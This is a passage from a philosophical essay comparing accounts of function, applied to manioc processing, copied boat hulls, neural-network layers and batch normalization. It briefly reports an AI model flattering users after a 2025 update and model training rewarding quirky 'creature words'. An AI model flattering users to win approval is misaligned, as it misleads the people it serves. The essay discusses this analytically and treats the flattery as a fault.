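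Hunters with red arrows average 11.2 animals and those with plain arrows average 8.8. If learners copy a hunter's whole kit in proportion to his catch, 56% of the next generation will have red arrows, up from 50%. Short arrows eventually disappear, and red paint settles at 80%, its share among hunters who started with long arrows. But painting a plain arrow red would never have helped anyone catch more animals. There was selection of red arrows only because there was selection for length, so the paint has no selected function.

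Henrich's equation doesn't distinguish between these, because the covariance is positive for both. To find out which feature was selected for, researchers have to change one feature and leave the others alone, or compare hunters who differ only in that feature. They should also check why people copied, because if young hunters copied red arrows because red caught their eye, the paint does have a selected function, which is to attract imitators.

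Sylvia's ham is a slightly different case because cutting off the ends was once useful. Griffiths calls a trait a vestige once it has been without its old use long enough that we would expect a useless trait to have shrunk or disappeared. His examples include details of stone buildings that builders carried over from wooden ones. The cut may not be a vestige yet, because only one or two cooks have had a chance to drop it. Its function may still be to fit a ham into a pan, even though Sylvia doesn't own that pan.

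### The four accounts applied to the same cases

The table lists verdicts on five effects of four features. The verdicts are based on the assumptions that resting manioc removes some cyanide and that the hull's curve makes the boat steadier.

| Feature and effect | Intentionalist | Houkes and Vermaas | Selected-effects | Causal-role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting manioc makes better bread | Yes | Yes | Yes, if this is why cooks keep the step | Yes, in explaining good bread |
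| Resting manioc removes cyanide | No, if cooks don't know it does | Not until somebody has grounds to plan on it | Only if better health helped to keep the step | Yes, in explaining safe food |
| A copied curve steadies a boat | No, if builders only copied | No, if builders only copied | Yes, if steadier boats left more copies | Yes, in explaining a seaworthy boat |
| A gated layer improves predictions | Yes | Yes, because of test results | Yes | Yes, in explaining a model's accuracy |
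| Creature words earn a higher reward | No | No | Only if the words themselves raised scores | Only if the words themselves raised scores |

Manioc is the most complicated case because resting it both removes poison and improves the bread. If Mercier and Morin are right that people keep the step for taste and texture, then resting is selected for better bread, and the removal of poison is a by-product. We could test this by looking for communities where resting has only one of these effects. If people rest a poison-free variety just as long, taste and texture are enough to sustain the step. If they also rest bitter manioc for dishes that resting doesn't improve, something else must be sustaining it.

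The answer may also depend on how far back we look. Perhaps people first kept the resting step because it prevented illness, and later came to like the bread. Griffiths counts only fairly recent selection, so removing cyanide would no longer be a function of the step. Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that a trait can persist because no alternatives turn up, or because of its other effects, and still have its old function. He suggests checking whether the trait has continued to be useful, and by that standard removing cyanide could still be a function of resting.

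If every builder had always cut the hull with the same curve, there would have been no boats without it to outperform, so strictly there would have been no selection. Artiga thinks this shouldn't matter, since an umbrella would be for keeping off rain even if only one model had ever existed. People keep making umbrellas because umbrellas work, whether or not they have ever compared them with anything else. This seems right, but it means that an artifact gets its function from being copied because it works, rather than from competition between designs.

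All four accounts agree that the gated layer has the function of improving predictions, because its inventor meant it to do that and tested whether it did. Test scores are enough for Houkes and Vermaas because, as De Ridder notes, an explanation of how a thing works is very good evidence that it can do its job, but other kinds of evidence are acceptable too. The accounts differ about whether the intermediate steps by which the layer improves predictions are also functions. If Lyu and colleagues are right that gating helps by letting a network correct its errors on different examples separately, then that effect is part of why engineers kept gating, which makes it a selected function. But it can't have been an intended function in 2020, because nobody had thought of it then.

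*Functions and Populations* (2024) defends a broad version of the selected-effects account, in which a function is an activity that caused a trait to persist or reproduce more than others in a population. This version can apply to training, even though training adjusts a model's weights and doesn't breed words. It requires that members of the population affect each other's chances. Answers to the same problem do this when training scores each one against the group's average, because one very good answer lowers the advantage of the rest. So creature words can have a selected function if they raised scores themselves. If they only came along with other playful language that raised scores, they have no selected function, just as the green balls have none.

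### Elster's demand for a feedback loop

Saying that a practice exists because it is useful can be a lazy way of explaining it. The social theorist Jon Elster complained that social scientists did this constantly. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), he allowed that an effect Y explains a practice X in this way only if:

1. X causes Y.
2. Y benefits some group.
3. The people who do X don't intend Y.
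4. The group doesn't recognize Y, or at least doesn't recognize that X causes it.
5. Y keeps X going through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

Elster thought that social scientists usually established the benefit and assumed the feedback loop. Henrich's account of manioc is open to this criticism. Removing cyanide plausibly meets the first four conditions, but it meets the fifth only if families who skipped the resting step became ill or died more often and others copied them less as a result. Nobody has shown that this happened among the Tukanoans, who may get enough protection from eating fish. If the benefit is better bread, the feedback loop is obvious, because a cook can taste the difference the same day. But the cooks know that resting improves their bread and want that result, so this benefit fails the third and fourth conditions and gives only an ordinary explanation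 by people's reasons.

The copied hull would meet all five conditions if Chartier was right that unsound boats sank before anyone copied them. Cummins might still object, because he argues that natural selection can't explain why an animal has a certain organ. Mutations produce new organs, and an animal's success doesn't alter its genes. A safe voyage doesn't reshape a hull either, but it leaves the boat in the harbour for the next builder to copy. It therefore helps to explain why the next builder's boat has that curve, though not how the first boat got it.

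Cummins came close to seeing this. His best candidate for a case in which a part's effect causes it to be there was a designer who notices a part doing something useful, expects it to do the same again, and puts one in a new system. In Chartier's harbour, a builder can copy the curve of a boat that came back without noticing what the curve does.

Creature words have the best-documented feedback loop, because OpenAI traced how rewarded answers ended up in later training data. They fail Elster's second condition because they benefited nobody in particular, but Millikan and Griffiths don't require a benefit to anyone. Griffiths mentions genes that spread by distorting cell division, even though inheriting two copies is disastrous for the animal. If the words themselves raised scores, they spread in much the same way.

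The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster asked for too much. People can have good evidence that a trait exists because it is useful before they know the mechanism, as naturalists arguably did before Darwin. His point is fair when the evidence is a pattern across many cases, such as communities keeping a step only where it helps. But a single useful practice has too many other possible explanations, so it is reasonable to insist on identifying the mechanism in that case.

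### What counts as a malfunction

Some of this dispute is only about words. A chemist who says that resting manioc is for removing cyanide and an anthropologist who says it is for making better bread may agree on everything that resting does and on why people do it. They can settle their argument if the chemist says "causal role" and the anthropologist says "intended function". Artiga proposes a single notion of function that comes in degrees. The clearest functions, such as a hammer's driving nails, are effects that people intend and that also explain why they keep making the thing. An effect that meets only one of these conditions, such as the totem pole's effect on group identity, is a marginal case. This arranges the examples neatly, but to place manioc among them, we still have to find out what the cooks intend and why the step survived.

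The choice of account matters more when something goes wrong. Suppose a factory finds a culture that sours manioc in an hour and gives it the right texture, but leaves the cyanide in. On the intentionalist account, the new step performs its function perfectly if the makers only have bread in mind. On a selected-effects account, it malfunctions only if the old step persisted partly because it removed cyanide. On Cummins's account, it isn't malfunctioning, because it never had the function of removing cyanide, but an inspector who analyses how the whole method makes manioc safe will see that something is missing. This approach is the most useful for safety, as long as the inspector thinks to ask about safety and not just taste.

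Batch normalization was intended for one function and selected for another. Its inventors meant it to keep each layer's inputs stable, but other engineers kept it because networks trained faster with it. When Santurkar and colleagues added noise that made those inputs unstable, networks still trained almost as fast, so whether the noise broke batch normalization depends on which of the two counts as its function.

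A trait's selected function explains why the trait is there, but it isn't a reason to want the trait to keep performing that function. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users. If training favoured flattery because users gave it a thumbs-up, then its selected function was to win approval, and a flattering answer that pleased a user was working as it should. OpenAI still reasonably treated the flattery as a fault.

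People may agree that something has malfunctioned and still be unable to repair it. De Ridder points out that we find the cause of a fault by comparing what a thing does with how it was supposed to work, but nobody's account of how to make Fogbank included the impurity.
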